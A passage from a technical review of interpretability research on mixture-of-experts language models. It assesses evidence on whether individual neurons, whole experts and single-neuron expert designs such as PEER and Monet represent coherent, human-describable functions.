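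Herbst and colleagues looked at neurons directly in six mixture-of-experts models and six dense ones. They used k-sparse probing, a method from Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues' *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023). A probe is a simple classifier that predicts from a network's activations whether a token has some property, and a k-sparse probe uses at most $k$ neurons.

To choose the neurons, the method compares each neuron's average activation on tokens with the property ($y = 1$) and without it ($y = 0$):

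$$a_j = \big|\,\mathbb{E}[h_j \mid y=1] - \mathbb{E}[h_j \mid y=0]\,\big|$$

Sparse probing keeps the $k$ neurons with the largest differences and trains a logistic regression on them. If a probe with one neuron does as well as one with 64, a single neuron detects the concept. If accuracy improves steadily as $k$ grows, the concept is spread over many neurons.

Herbst and colleagues tested 58 concepts: 16 parts of speech, 12 elements of LaTeX (a typesetting language for mathematics), 20 elements of program code and 10 surface properties of text, such as whether a token contains a digit. For each concept they collected 5,000 tokens, half of which had the property. They trained probes on $k$ = 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 neurons in every layer of the dense models and every expert of the mixture-of-experts models, then kept the best result for each concept and $k$. An expert's probe used only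 the tokens that the router had sent to that expert. They scored the probes by F1, which has a maximum of 1 and combines precision (the share of the probe's positive predictions that are correct) with recall (the share of true cases it finds).

The mixture-of-experts models did better in nearly every comparison, across all four groups of concepts. The difference was largest with a single neuron, where their best experts often scored close to the maximum.

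Herbst and colleagues checked whether the larger total size of these models explained the result by comparing OLMoE-1B-7B with the dense OLMo-7B. Both have about 7 billion parameters, but OLMoE uses only about 1 billion per token, and it scored clearly higher. Scores also rose as routing became sparser. Mixtral 8x7B, which selects two of eight experts, beat the dense models but scored noticeably lower than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which selects eight of 128. Herbst and colleagues conclude that sparse routing, not size, is the main cause.

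### The best of many neurons

Keeping the best result favours the model with more candidates. The next table gives the number of candidates in each model, calculated from the published layer sizes. A group is one layer in a dense model and one expert in the other models. The last column is calculated assuming that tokens are spread evenly over the experts and that a quarter of the tokens are held out for testing, as in the study.

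| Model | Routing sparsity | Groups searched | Neurons searched | Test tokens per probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | dense | 32 | 352,256 | 1,250 |
| Qwen3-4B | dense | 36 | 350,208 | 1,250 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.25 | 256 | 3,670,016 | about 310 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.125 | 768 | 2,211,840 | about 160 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.125 | 1,024 | 1,048,576 | about 160 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.063 | 6,144 | 4,718,592 | about 80 |

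OLMoE and OLMo-7B have a similar total number of parameters, but OLMoE has three times as many neurons. If each neuron in either model had a 1 in 500,000 chance of being a good detector of some concept, OLMo-7B would have a 51% chance of containing at least one such detector and OLMoE would have an 88% chance, even though their neurons would be equally good on average.

The number of neurons can't fully explain the differences in score, because Mixtral has nearly four-fifths as many as Qwen3-30B-A3B and still scored noticeably lower. But as routing becomes sparser, the number of groups also rises and the number of test tokens falls. A score based on 80 tokens varies a good deal by chance, and chance will raise the best of 6,144 such scores more than the best of 256 steadier ones. Herbst and colleagues report scores on held-out tokens, which protects each probe from overfitting, but they describe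 no further set of tokens for choosing the best group. Its score is therefore probably too high, and more so for the sparser models.

The restriction to routed tokens may matter even more. The original 5,000 tokens are balanced, but those that reach a particular expert may not be. If 90% of the sampled tokens that reach an expert are LaTeX superscripts, a probe that ignores the neurons and always predicts "superscript" has a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 1, for an F1 score of 0.95. On the balanced sample for a dense layer, the same probe scores 0.67. Herbst and colleagues acknowledge that the router has already acted as a coarse filter and say that they wanted to measure what each expert represents within its own share of the tokens. They don't mention rebalancing that share, so the router's filtering may partly explain a high score.

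A single neuron can also score highly for a concept while responding to other things. For example, a neuron that fires on every superscript and, for unrelated reasons, on 5% of all other tokens would have an F1 score of about 0.98 on a balanced sample. If superscripts make up 1% of ordinary text, only about one in six of its activations there would be on a superscript. This applies to dense models too, but it means the probe is a better measure of how concentrated a concept is than of whether a neuron is monosemantic.

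A fair comparison would sample the same number of neurons from each model and score them on the same tokens. A neuron in an unselected expert would count as zero, since it contributes nothing to the output. Researchers would choose the best neuron on one set of tokens and report its score on another. Repeating the search with shuffled labels would show how high the best score gets by chance.

The study's appendices on probing contain none of these checks. Herbst and colleagues did subtract a chance baseline for a different measure, using the score of a simulated expert that receives random tokens.

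Later work provides only a partial control. In *Mixture of Wide Experts*, Mankash, Prasad and colleagues (2026) trained small dense and mixture-of-experts models that did nearly the same amount of computation per token, using the same 10 billion tokens of science and code. A language model described a unit from 20 passages that strongly activated it, then judged how well the description fitted 20 new passages. The researchers corrected the score for descriptions so vague that they also fitted other units, so 0 means no better than a description borrowed from another unit and 1 is perfect.

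The dense model scored 0.375 and the mixture-of-experts model 0.268. After a random rotation, the scores were 0.375 and 0.289, so neither model's own axes were easier to describe than arbitrary ones. These models are much better matched than OLMoE and OLMo-7B, but the scores are for coordinates of the layer's output, not neurons inside the experts. No activation function acts on those coordinates and all the experts write to them, so under the symmetry test there is no reason to expect them to be special. Mankash and colleagues have released the models, so someone could apply the same judge to the neurons inside the experts.

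So far, the probes support the claim that, for many familiar concepts, mixture-of-experts models contain a single neuron that detects the concept well among the tokens it receives. This is useful to someone looking for such a neuron, however many neurons were searched to find it. The probes don't establish that a typical neuron in an expert is easier to interpret than a typical neuron in a dense layer.

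### From neurons to whole experts

If most of an expert's neurons have one job each, and the router sends the expert only related tokens, the expert as a whole might have a job that a person can describe. Herbst and colleagues tested this with automatic labelling. A router's choice alone doesn't show that an expert did much, since its output may be close to zero. They therefore ranked text by the size of the expert's contribution to the residual stream, which is its routing weight multiplied by the length of its output vector:

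$$g_i(x)\,\lVert E_i(x)\rVert_2$$

The researchers split 2 million tokens into 32-token passages and, for each expert, selected the 40 passages where it contributed most strongly. They gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview 20 of these, together with the next words that the expert's output promoted most, and had it generate a one-sentence label. They then gave the same model the label and 20 other passages, ten from the expert's strongest and ten from other experts in the layer, and had it classify which ones fitted the label.

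Across roughly 1,100 experts in OLMoE, ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, most labels had F1 scores above 0.8. Qwen3, which has the sparsest routing of the three, had the highest average score. Labels that failed were often too narrow. One OLMoE expert was labeled as completing common abbreviations because 11 of its 20 passages contained "i.e.". But the expert also completed ordinary words, file paths and web addresses, so the label matched only three of the ten positive test passages.

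Herbst and colleagues then checked whether the labels predict what experts do in new text. They chose ten random experts from each of three OLMoE layers and had Gemini write 20 short texts for each expert, using only its label. Each text had a trigger word, where the expert should run, and a target word that the expert should make more likely. For an expert labelled as handling role-playing games, one text was about a boss with high resistance to physical attacks, and the target was "damage". The researchers ranked all 64 experts in the layer by their direct contribution to the target's score.

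In most cases the labelled expert ranked first or among the top eight. OLMoE runs only eight experts per token, so ranking in the top eight mostly shows that the router selected the expert and that its contribution wasn't negative. Still, a random expert would be selected only one time in eight, so the labels clearly predict routing. Ranking first is stronger evidence because it also depends on the expert's output.

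The control is weaker than it looks. On texts written for other experts, the labelled expert wasn't selected in 80% of cases, but if routing were uniform, each expert would be left out 87.5% of the time. The test also estimates each expert's contribution from its output vector, rather than removing the expert to see whether the prediction changes.

### Narrow tasks

Researchers had disagreed about whether experts specialise in broad subjects, such as biology, or in particular tokens and syntax. Herbst and colleagues argue that experts perform narrow tasks. One expert in OLMoE's last layer closes brackets in LaTeX formulas. Others continue chemical suffixes or complete phrases after "and" and "or". Some are closer to subject specialists, such as one that works mostly on patents and legal documents.

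To support this with numbers, they grouped OLMoE's vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 clusters of similar tokens. They then measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how far the tokens each expert receives depart from the average for its layer, and did the same for the tokens it promotes.

| Expert | Received, 10 clusters | Received, 5,000 clusters | Promoted, 10 clusters | Promoted, 5,000 clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
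| LaTeX brackets | 0.012 | 0.065 | 0.049 | 0.349 |
| Role-playing games | 0.028 | 0.102 | 0.106 | 0.417 |
| Fragments of Asian and African names | 0.112 | 0.176 | 0.033 | 0.130 |

The bracket expert receives a wide range of tokens but promotes a very narrow range, so an analyst who looked only at the tokens it receives would miss what it does. The expert for name fragments receives a much narrower range of tokens than the bracket expert, and its output is more varied.

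Herbst and colleagues also take the higher scores with 5,000 clusters as evidence that experts perform narrow tasks. This evidence is weak because merging clusters can never increase the measure they used, so even an expert on a broad subject would usually score higher with finer clusters. The low scores with ten clusters are more informative. An expert on a broad subject should already score high there if the clusters correspond to subjects, although at least one of the ten is a collection of word stems.

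### A stricter test of the labels

The labels and the test passages came from the 40 passages, out of about 62,500, where an expert contributed most. A label can describe those passages well without describing what the expert does on the others.

*RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) applied the same labelling method under harder conditions. They counted a passage as positive if the router had selected the expert at least once, even if the expert contributed little. They used 15 positive and 85 negative passages per expert, so the proportion of positives was close to the share of tokens an expert receives. They also required a match in context, not only a plausible token. The labels scored an average of 0.383 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.305 on OLMoE.

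Lasy and colleagues point out that these figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones. Answering "yes" to every passage scores 0.67 when half the passages are positive and 0.26 when 15% are. A score of 0.8 on the original test is therefore closer to the baseline than it seems, and 0.305 is only slightly above the baseline for its test. On OLMoE, a list of each expert's 100 most frequent tokens scored 0.342, better than the labels. The labels for 19% of OLMoE's experts were so narrow that they scored zero.

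Lasy and colleagues were promoting their own method, and they used different language models to write and judge the labels. But we would expect this gap if the labels describe what an expert does when it is most active and miss much of what it does the rest of the time. Lasy and colleagues say the gap arises because a single expert handles many unrelated features, and passages chosen by one measure, such as the size of the expert's contribution, can't cover them all.

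## Is each expert a coherent unit or a mixed collection?

If a label describes an expert only when it is most active, the other tokens the expert processes may have nothing in common with one another. Which tokens reach an expert could be an accident of training, and several experiments suggest that a model can do well even when tokens are divided among experts by accident.

### Arbitrary divisions that work

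In *Hash Layers For Large Sparse Models*, Roller, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2021) removed the router. Before training, they assigned each token in the vocabulary to an expert, in the simplest case at random, and that token went to the same expert in every context. Their main model, trained on Reddit discussions, had 64 experts in one layer and ran one per token. Its vocabulary had 8,008 tokens, so each expert handled about 125 unrelated ones.

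The table shows validation perplexity, where lower is better.

| How tokens reach experts | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model without experts | 24.90 |
| Learned router (Switch Transformer) | 23.65 |
| Random expert for each vocabulary token | 23.22 |
| Similar tokens share an expert | 23.90 |
| Similar tokens go to different experts | 23.17 |
| Expert depends only on position in the text | 25.07 |

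Random assignment beat the learned router. The most coherent experts, which received similar tokens, did worse than experts with randomly assigned tokens. Roller and colleagues suggest that the layer is most useful for making fine distinctions, which are needed mainly between similar tokens. Assignment by position was just as stable as the other methods but gave no benefit, so the division must depend on the text's content.

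Fixed assignment doesn't always outperform learned routing. With five expert layers of 16 experts each, the learned router was slightly ahead (23.00 compared with 23.21), and Wong and colleagues cite studies in which fixed assignment did worse at scale. But the model with random experts still worked well even though those experts were mixed collections by design, so a model's good performance isn't evidence that its experts are coherent.

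Fan, Messmer and Jaggi (2024), in *Towards an Empirical Understanding of MoE Design Choices*, compared a learned router with one frozen at its random starting values and one redrawn at random at every training step. Their models were about the size of GPT-2 small, with four experts per layer, two of which ran for each token.

In *Self-Routing*, Mohamud, Wagner and Ravanelli (2026) made the same comparison with eight experts per layer and about 521 million parameters. In the table, the ordinary model replaces each group of experts with one feed-forward layer the size of a single expert.

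| Test text | Learned router | Frozen random router | Redrawn router | Ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia in four languages (Fan) | 9.91 | 9.81 | 11.75 | 11.82 |
| OpenWebText (Fan) | 22.63 | 22.69 | 26.88 | 26.20 |
| WikiText (Mohamud) | 26.7 | 27.0 | 34.6 | 33.6 |

Freezing the router made almost no difference, but redrawing it removed the whole benefit of having experts. With redrawing, a model that ran two experts per token did about as well as one with a single layer of the same size. This is probably because each expert kept receiving a new random sample of tokens, so every expert had to learn the same general job. A stable division of tokens lets experts learn different jobs, even if the division is arbitrary.

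Fan and colleagues point out, however, that the rest of the network can adapt to a frozen router, which makes the routing less arbitrary than it sounds. The router in the earlier example, with vectors $(2, 0)$, $(-1, 1)$, $(1, -0.5)$ and $(1, -1)$, sends the token $(1, 2)$ to experts 1 and 2. If experts 1 and 4 would handle this token better, training can change the earlier layers so that the token arrives as $(2, -1)$. The scores are then 4, −3, 2.5 and 3, and experts 1 and 4 run. The network can therefore learn which tokens to group together while the router stays fixed.

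Mohamud and colleagues found signs of this adaptation in an even simpler design. Their own method has no router weights. In a layer with eight experts, it reads eight fixed coordinates of the token's vector and uses them directly as the scores. After training, tokens that went to different experts were clearly separated in those coordinates and less so in others. Perplexity on WikiText was 27.4 when the method used the last eight coordinates and 26.5 when it used a random set. (This design also privileges the coordinates it reads, because one can name them before training starts.)

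Learned routing matters more in one newer test. In *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts*, Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026) trained models of about 80 million parameters with 1,024 very small experts per layer. A standard linear router reached a perplexity of 32.76. Their own router, which compares tokens and experts in a 64-dimensional space, reached 33.93, or 35.03 when the expert vectors were random and frozen. An ordinary model with the same computation per token reached 34.49, so the frozen version gained nothing from having experts. They ran the frozen version only once, but the gap between it and the learned version was far larger than the variation between repeated runs of the learned version.

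The frozen-router result has therefore held up with a few large experts but failed with many tiny ones. All these models are very small by current standards, so the experiments leave open whether a frozen router would suffice for a model with hundreds of billions of parameters.

Even a learned router's division of tokens among experts can be far from ideal. In *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the router's choices in four pretrained models, including OLMoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B, with other sets of experts that use the same amount of computation. The router chose well for tokens that the model predicted confidently. For less certain tokens, which matter most in hard reasoning, its preferences were a poor guide to which experts would help, and better choices were consistently available. The researchers attribute this to training, because the prediction loss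 evaluates only the experts that ran. An expert therefore receives some tokens because the router chose poorly, and a description of what the expert does need not fit those tokens.

### Similar tokens go to similar experts

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, give a general account of how a router divides tokens. A standard router is a linear map, so two tokens with similar vectors must get similar scores. If $P$ is the matrix whose rows are the router's vectors, and $x$ and $x'$ are two tokens, then

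$$\lVert Px - Px' \rVert \;\le\; \lVert P\,\Pi \rVert\,\lVert \Pi(x - x') \rVert \;+\; \lVert P(I - \Pi)(x - x') \rVert$$

Here $\Pi$ keeps only the directions along which tokens vary most. If those directions account for nearly all the variation, the last term is negligible. The difference in scores is then limited by how far apart the tokens are in those directions and how strongly the router responds to those directions.

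The bound ensures that similar tokens get similar scores, but very different tokens can also get the same scores. OLMoE's router, for example, reduces each token to 64 numbers, and tokens can differ in ways that don't change those numbers. The paper's abstract calls similarity between tokens "both necessary and sufficient" for similar expert use. In its measurements on five pretrained models, similar tokens did have similar scores, but so did some dissimilar tokens, which shows that similarity isn't necessary.

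Tokens with similar scores don't always go to the same experts either. The example router gives experts 2 and 3 scores of 0.41 and 0.395 for the token $(1.2, 1.61)$, and 0.39 and 0.405 for the token $(1.2, 1.59)$. Expert 1 scores highest for both tokens, but expert 2 ranks second for the first token and expert 3 ranks second for the other.

Load balancing changes which similarities count. Suppose that every token's vector is a shared part $\mu$ plus an individual part that averages to zero. When scores are small, the softmax is almost linear, and expert $i$'s average probability is roughly

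$$\frac{1}{N} + \frac{e_i \cdot \mu - m}{N}$$

where $m$ is the average of $e_j \cdot \mu$ over all $N$ experts. With four experts, an expert whose score for the shared part is 0.1 above average gets an average probability of 0.275 instead of 0.25. A balancing penalty can remove this excess only by making the shared part score the same for every expert. The router then chooses by what distinguishes tokens from one another and disregards what they have in common.

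The load-balancing penalty is one part of the training loss, so Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick expected it to have only a partial effect. They found such an effect in gpt-oss-20b, where tokens in the same text become more alike in deeper layers while routing depends less and less on what they share. Two models trained without a balancing loss didn't show this pattern. But those models also used the Muon optimiser, and in one of them tokens didn't become more alike with depth, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of balancing.

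### The same question, different experts

If experts specialised in the content of a problem, two correct solutions to the same mathematical question should use mostly the same experts. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick tested this with 30 competition questions and solutions written by 60 models. They ran each solution through three mixture-of-experts models and, for each model, recorded the smallest set of experts that covered 80% of expert selections. They measured the overlap between two solutions by dividing the number of experts in both sets by the number in either. For example, two sets of 20 experts with 15 in common have an overlap of 15/25, or 60%.

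When different writers solved the same question, the experts chosen for their solutions overlapped by about 60%. The overlap was about the same when one writer solved different questions, and much higher when one writer solved the same question repeatedly. So the way a solution is written affects the choice of experts about as much as the question does. This fits poorly with the idea of an algebra expert or a geometry expert, but it is what one would expect if experts handle things like closing brackets or continuing common phrases, which differ between writers.

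Subject matter sometimes made no visible difference to which experts a model used. When gpt-oss-20b read a difficult exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon, it used nearly the same experts in its later layers for both. Keeping only 12 of the 32 experts in the last two layers, chosen from a single handwritten paragraph, raised prediction loss by less than 10% on several kinds of prompt. Removing the same experts did much more damage once the text included an answer.

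Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick suggest that these late layers are already preparing the model's output, which begins similarly whatever the prompt. They did not see a comparable collapse in ERNIE-4.5, which doesn't write out its reasoning first. A researcher who records experts only while a model reads its prompt could therefore conclude that they don't specialise, even if they do while the model writes its answer.

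### Does geometry make experts any less real?

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick conclude that specialisation comes from how a model arranges its token vectors, not from the routing architecture. The experiments with frozen routers fit this view, because in them only the arrangement of the token vectors adapted.

The same could be said of neurons. A neuron's pre-activation is also a dot product between the token's vector and learned weights, so similar tokens activate similar neurons. This explains how a curve detector in a vision network works without making it any less of a curve detector.

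Geometry also explains only which tokens reach an expert. The expert's output depends on its own weights, so a different expert would return something else for the same token. The experts in turn affect the geometry, because their outputs go into the residual stream, from which all later routers read. An expert's neurons also share a multiplier, which makes the expert a privileged unit even if the router's choices have no recognisable pattern.

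The geometric account does undermine the inference from privilege to meaning. The router divides token vectors into groups, and nothing in its design makes the boundaries between them match the categories people use. In a version of Fan and colleagues' model that sent whole passages to experts, the learned router didn't separate English, German, French and Italian. When they assigned each language its own expert by hand, the model gained no advantage, with a perplexity of 11.72 compared with 11.61 for a comparable learned router.

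### Experts that serve every subject

Some experts seem to run on nearly every kind of text. *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) examined OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B on texts from different domains and found that they used largely the same experts, which it calls a "standing committee". The average overlap between domains was about 0.87 in all three models, on the same scale as the 60% figure above, but it fell to 0.53 in Qwen3's most distinctive case.

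It also reports how unevenly routers distribute weight among experts, using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all experts get equal weight and close to 1 if a few get nearly all of it. The values were 0.90 for OLMoE and 0.95 for Qwen3. Top-k routing can produce values this high by itself. For any single token, OLMoE's router gives 56 of its 64 experts a weight of zero, so the Gini coefficient for that token is at least 0.875. For Qwen3, which selects eight of 128, the minimum is 0.9375. Averaging such values over tokens would give results close to the reported ones even if every token used different experts, so the overlap between domains is better evidence for a shared group.

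Zhang and colleagues found a similar mixture of general and specialised groups when they divided an ordinary T5 model into experts, so shared groups don't require a trained router. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick attribute the shared groups to information common to tokens from all domains, such as syntax. They also caution that earlier studies of this kind used short texts, often under 200 tokens, and that expert use can change considerably over a long answer.

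Experts can be coherent even when different domains share them. An expert that handles punctuation, for example, would run in every domain and still serve a single function. But the overlap rules out medicine, law and programming each having their own set of experts.

### Unrelated features in one expert

Lasy and colleagues tested more directly whether the inputs to one expert belong together. They note that text contains far more fine-grained categories than a layer has experts, so each expert has to handle several. These categories could be related, such as anatomy, diseases and surgery, or unrelated. They call the unrelated case superposed specialisation, by analogy with neurons that represent several features at once.

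They used sparse autoencoders to break the token vectors into features and estimated which features most affected whether the router selected a given expert. For each expert they took the 20 most predictive ones. A language model described each feature in words, and an algorithm sorted all the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning. An expert with one narrow domain would have all 20 features in one cluster. If features fell into 50 equally large clusters at random, the expected number of clusters among 20 features would be

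$$50\left(1 - \left(\tfrac{49}{50}\right)^{20}\right) \approx 16.6$$

The average was 11.3 for gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 for OLMoE, each measured in a late layer. One expert responded both to C and C++ preprocessor directives and to herbs and spices, and another responded both to medical conditions and to electronic components.

Experts are thus more coherent than random collections, but closer to random than to a single cluster. The true gap from chance is probably somewhat smaller, because features picked at random land in the same cluster more often when clusters vary in size. If half the clusters held 80% of the features, chance would give 15.7 clusters. A single cluster is also a very strict standard, since an expert that really specialized in medicine might well cover several of the 50. But eleven is more than a fifth of the total, which is a lot for one subject.

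Lasy and colleagues offer two reasons why unrelated features would share an expert. First, features that rarely occur together, such as herbs and preprocessor directives, interfere little with each other. Second, if a batch contains only a few subjects, a load-balancing penalty spreads each subject's tokens over all the experts. The second reason seems weaker for OLMoE, whose training batches held about 4 million tokens and presumably covered many subjects, unless the penalty applied to smaller portions of each batch.

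They then wrote descriptions that allow for mixed experts. For each expert and each of 45 features, a language model received examples of tokens with that feature, some sent to the expert and others sent elsewhere. It combined the examples for all 45 features into one description of the expert, which a second model used to predict whether the expert ran in new passages. The average score was 0.49 for gpt-oss-20b and 0.60 for OLMoE, compared with 0.38 and 0.31 for labels made with Herbst and colleagues' method.

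The sparse autoencoder seems to account for much of the improvement. Descriptions written from complete passages in which the expert ran, without the division into features, scored 0.42 on gpt-oss-20b. They were too broad. They matched 81% of the passages in which the expert ran, but it ran in only 30% of the passages they matched. With the features, these figures were 64% and 47%, so even the better descriptions were wrong more often than right when they predicted that an expert had run. The descriptions also get longer as they cover more features, and a long list that predicts an expert well suggests that no single concept would describe it.

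Other studies seem to show that some experts have a clear role. Lasy and colleagues cite work in which removing half the experts left most of a model's programming ability intact, and work in which switching off a few experts reliably changed whether the model refused unsafe requests. They argue that such results show that an expert takes part in a task, but not what else it does. An expert that often runs on Spanish text may still run mostly on other kinds of input.

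### When routers do find real clusters

There is also a mathematical argument that routers can discover genuine structure. Kawata, Matsutani and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Provably Detect and Learn the Latent Cluster Structure*, studied artificial data that fall into several clusters. Each cluster $c$ has its own centre $v_c$, its own rule $f_c$, and a share of one global rule $g$:

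$$y = f_c(w_c \cdot x) + s_c\, g(w_g \cdot x) + \text{noise}, \qquad \sum_c s_c = 0$$

The last condition makes the clusters conflict. With two clusters and $s_1 = 1$, $s_2 = -1$, the global rule raises the answer in one cluster and lowers it by the same amount in the other. A single network that learns from both gets opposite training signals for $w_g$, which nearly cancel. Kawata and colleagues prove that, in an example of this kind, the single network's neurons never align with $w_g$ much better than they did by chance at the start.

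A mixture of experts can avoid this conflict. By chance, each expert starts slightly closer to one cluster's rule than to the others, and training increases this difference. Once the experts differ, the router gets a useful signal and learns to recognise the cluster centres. Each expert then receives data from its own cluster, where the global rule no longer cancels out, and learns both rules. With enough data and neurons, the mixture provably reaches any desired accuracy with a probability of at least 99%.

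The procedure differs a good deal from ordinary training. It trains the experts and the router in separate phases, resets the experts after the router has learned, and then switches to a router that runs every expert with a score of at least zero. More importantly, the data consist of well-separated clusters from the start. The theorem shows that routers can find such clusters when they exist and their tasks conflict, but whether ordinary text has this structure is an empirical question.

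The theorem is compatible with the results from frozen routers. Kawata and colleagues' router reads the raw input, which training can't rearrange, so the router itself has to learn. In a transformer, earlier layers can learn to move related tokens together before they reach the router, even if the router is frozen.

### Two studies of the same model

Herbst and colleagues could describe most OLMoE experts in one sentence each, but labels made the same way did poorly in a stricter test by Lasy and colleagues on the same model. The tests used different scoring rules, and labels had to predict the expert's strongest effects on the residual stream in the first test and the router's choices in the second.

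The choice of passages alone could explain much of the gap. OLMoE selects eight of 64 experts, so with even routing an expert would process about 250,000 of the 2 million tokens that Herbst and colleagues used. The 40 passages used to write and test each label contain 1,280 tokens, or about 0.5% of that number. An expert could have one clear function that produces its largest outputs and many minor functions that account for most of the tokens it processes. Both studies would then be right, because one describes the expert's largest outputs and the other describes everything it processes.

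Which of these matters more depends on how an expert's influence is distributed across its tokens. If the strongest 1% of tokens accounted for half of the expert's total contribution to the residual stream, a label for those tokens would describe a good part of what the expert does, but if they accounted for only 3%, it would describe very little. Scoring descriptions on all routed tokens, with each token weighted by the size of the expert's contribution, would help decide this, but neither study reports such a score.

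The OLMoE expert that closes LaTeX brackets receives a wide range of tokens but promotes only a very narrow range. Formulas appear in texts on physics, economics and statistics, so the features that predict when it is selected could fall into many clusters of meaning even though it does one thing. A count of 11 clusters therefore shows that an expert's inputs are varied, not that it performs 11 operations.

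Herbs and preprocessor directives are harder to explain this way, because it isn't obvious what operation both would need. Lasy and colleagues think experts may well group inputs by the processing they require, possibly with several separate operations inside one expert, but leave the question to future work. They also note that their findings are compatible with the toy models of Chaudhari and colleagues, in which experts had little interference among their features. An expert's weights can keep features separate even when the router sends it a varied mix of them.

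The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. Herbst and colleagues also reject the idea that most experts cover broad subjects, and the overlap between domains, the mathematics solutions and the feature clusters are all evidence against it. It also seems that many experts have a recognisable theme when they contribute most, but that this theme is a poor guide to the other inputs the router sends them.

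It is not yet known whether an expert processes a mixed set of inputs in one way or several, but researchers could test this on OLMoE with existing tools. They could group all the tokens that reach an expert by their sparse autoencoder features and compare the expert's output vectors between groups. If herbs and preprocessor directives produced outputs in similar directions, the expert would have one function that people had failed to name. If the directions were unrelated, the expert would be several small units that share a router vector.

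## Do units become clearer as they shrink to single neurons?

If one expert can contain several small units that share a router vector, a designer could give each unit its own. In the extreme case, every expert is a single neuron, and the router chooses among thousands or even a million of them. A single neuron has less room for separate functions than an expert with 2,048 neurons, but it can still respond to several unrelated things, and training may encourage this.

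### Why a neuron that fires alone can have several meanings

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes several attempts at Anthropic to train models without superposition by making their activations very sparse. In the most extreme version, only one neuron could be active at a time. This removed superposition, but individual neurons still responded to unrelated features.

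They explain this with a small example. Suppose every text contains exactly one of four equally common features, A, B, C and D, and each feature is followed by a different token. The model predicts the next token only from whether its single neuron fires. Its loss is the cross-entropy, the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct token.

If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts the correct token with certainty in a quarter of cases. In the rest it splits its prediction evenly among three tokens, so the average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always splits its prediction evenly between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favors the neuron that fires on both.

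In this example, the loss depends only on the share $q$ of texts that make the neuron fire:

$$\mathcal{L} = \ln 4 + q\ln q + (1-q)\ln(1-q)$$

The loss is lowest when the neuron fires half the time, whether or not the features that trigger it have anything in common. Firing on a single feature can give the lowest loss if that feature is common enough, but most features of language are rare. If A occurs in half the texts and the other three features in a sixth each, for example, firing on A alone gives a loss of 0.55, compared with 0.61 for firing on A and B.

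The problem also goes away when there are enough neurons. With four neurons, one of which fires at a time, each feature can have its own neuron and the loss is zero. With three, two features have to share a neuron and the loss is at least 0.35. Conditional computation makes it practical to have many more neurons, so it could reduce the need to share, though a language model may never have enough neurons for every feature.

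The argument also depends on the loss function. If the same model minimised the squared error of its predicted probabilities, both versions of the neuron would score 0.5, so training would favour neither. Results from toy models of experts, which learn to reconstruct their inputs, may therefore not carry over to language models, which train on cross-entropy. Bricken and colleagues concluded that changes to the architecture can't produce a fully monosemantic language model, but this doesn't rule out neurons that are clearer than usual.

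When several units can be active together, their combinations can carry meanings that separate descriptions of each unit would miss. A comment on *Interpretable by Construction*, a forum post by a developer of models with very small experts, gives an example in which one unit active alone means "dog", another active alone means "cat", and both together mean "bird".

### PEER and Monet

*Mixture of A Million Experts* (He, 2024) introduced PEER, a layer that chooses among more than a million experts, each with one hidden neuron and an activation function. PEER was meant to improve performance for the same computation, and the paper reports that it did so compared with dense layers and mixtures of large experts.

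A standard router would have to score all million experts for every token. PEER instead arranges them in a grid, for example with 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns. It scores the rows with one half of a vector derived from the token and the columns with the other half, then adds each expert's row and column scores to get its total. The eight best experts must be among the 64 where the eight best rows cross the eight best columns, so the router needs only 2,048 short dot products and 64 sums instead of a million dot products.

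The experts still take up memory. Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025) calculate in *MONET* that a million experts need 4.3 billion parameters per layer at a model width of 2,048. A model with 1.3 billion active parameters would have to store another 103 billion for its experts.

Their own design, Monet, has 262,144 experts per layer but builds them from shared parts. In one version, expert $(i, j)$ combines one of 512 first matrices with one of 512 second matrices:

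$$E_{ij}(x) = V_j\, f(U_i x + b_i) + c_j$$

Another version splits each expert into a left and a right half instead. In both versions, Monet's experts aren't independent. Expert (3, 2) shares its first matrix with 511 others. If a router selects first matrices 3 and 7 and second matrices 2 and 5, it gets all four combinations, even if some aren't useful.

Monet also saves less computation than its sparse routing suggests. To run efficiently on GPUs, it processes all the parts for every token and gives the unselected ones a weight of zero.

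The evidence that single experts have single meanings consists mainly of examples. Park and colleagues label one expert "Chemical Compounds", and the text with its highest routing scores includes the letters in "HClO" and "SO2", but also product names such as "Formula F2" and the phrase "the formulas, R3 and R4". The expert may well respond to one pattern, but "codes made of letters and digits" would describe it better than "Chemical Compounds". Park and colleagues also report that they could remove knowledge of particular subjects or languages without harming general performance, but this is evidence about groups of experts, which may specialise even if single experts don't.

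Monet scored slightly lower than dense models of similar size. After training on 100 billion tokens, a dense Llama-style model with 1.3 billion parameters averaged 48.4% on eight benchmarks, while the two versions of Monet, with 1.4 billion, averaged 46.3% and 47.8%. At about 4 billion parameters, the dense model averaged 52.0% and the two Monet versions averaged 50.3% and 51.1%. Passing the feed-forward outputs of Gemma 2 2B through sparse autoencoders lowered its average much more, from 57.1% to 47.3%.

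### MoE-X and a test on chess

Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, compared several of these designs by training small models on the written moves of chess games. The moves determine the position on the board, so researchers can check whether a neuron tracks a fact about that position. One measure, coverage, takes the neuron that best detects each property of the board and averages the F1 scores. Another, reconstruction, measures how well the activations reveal the position.

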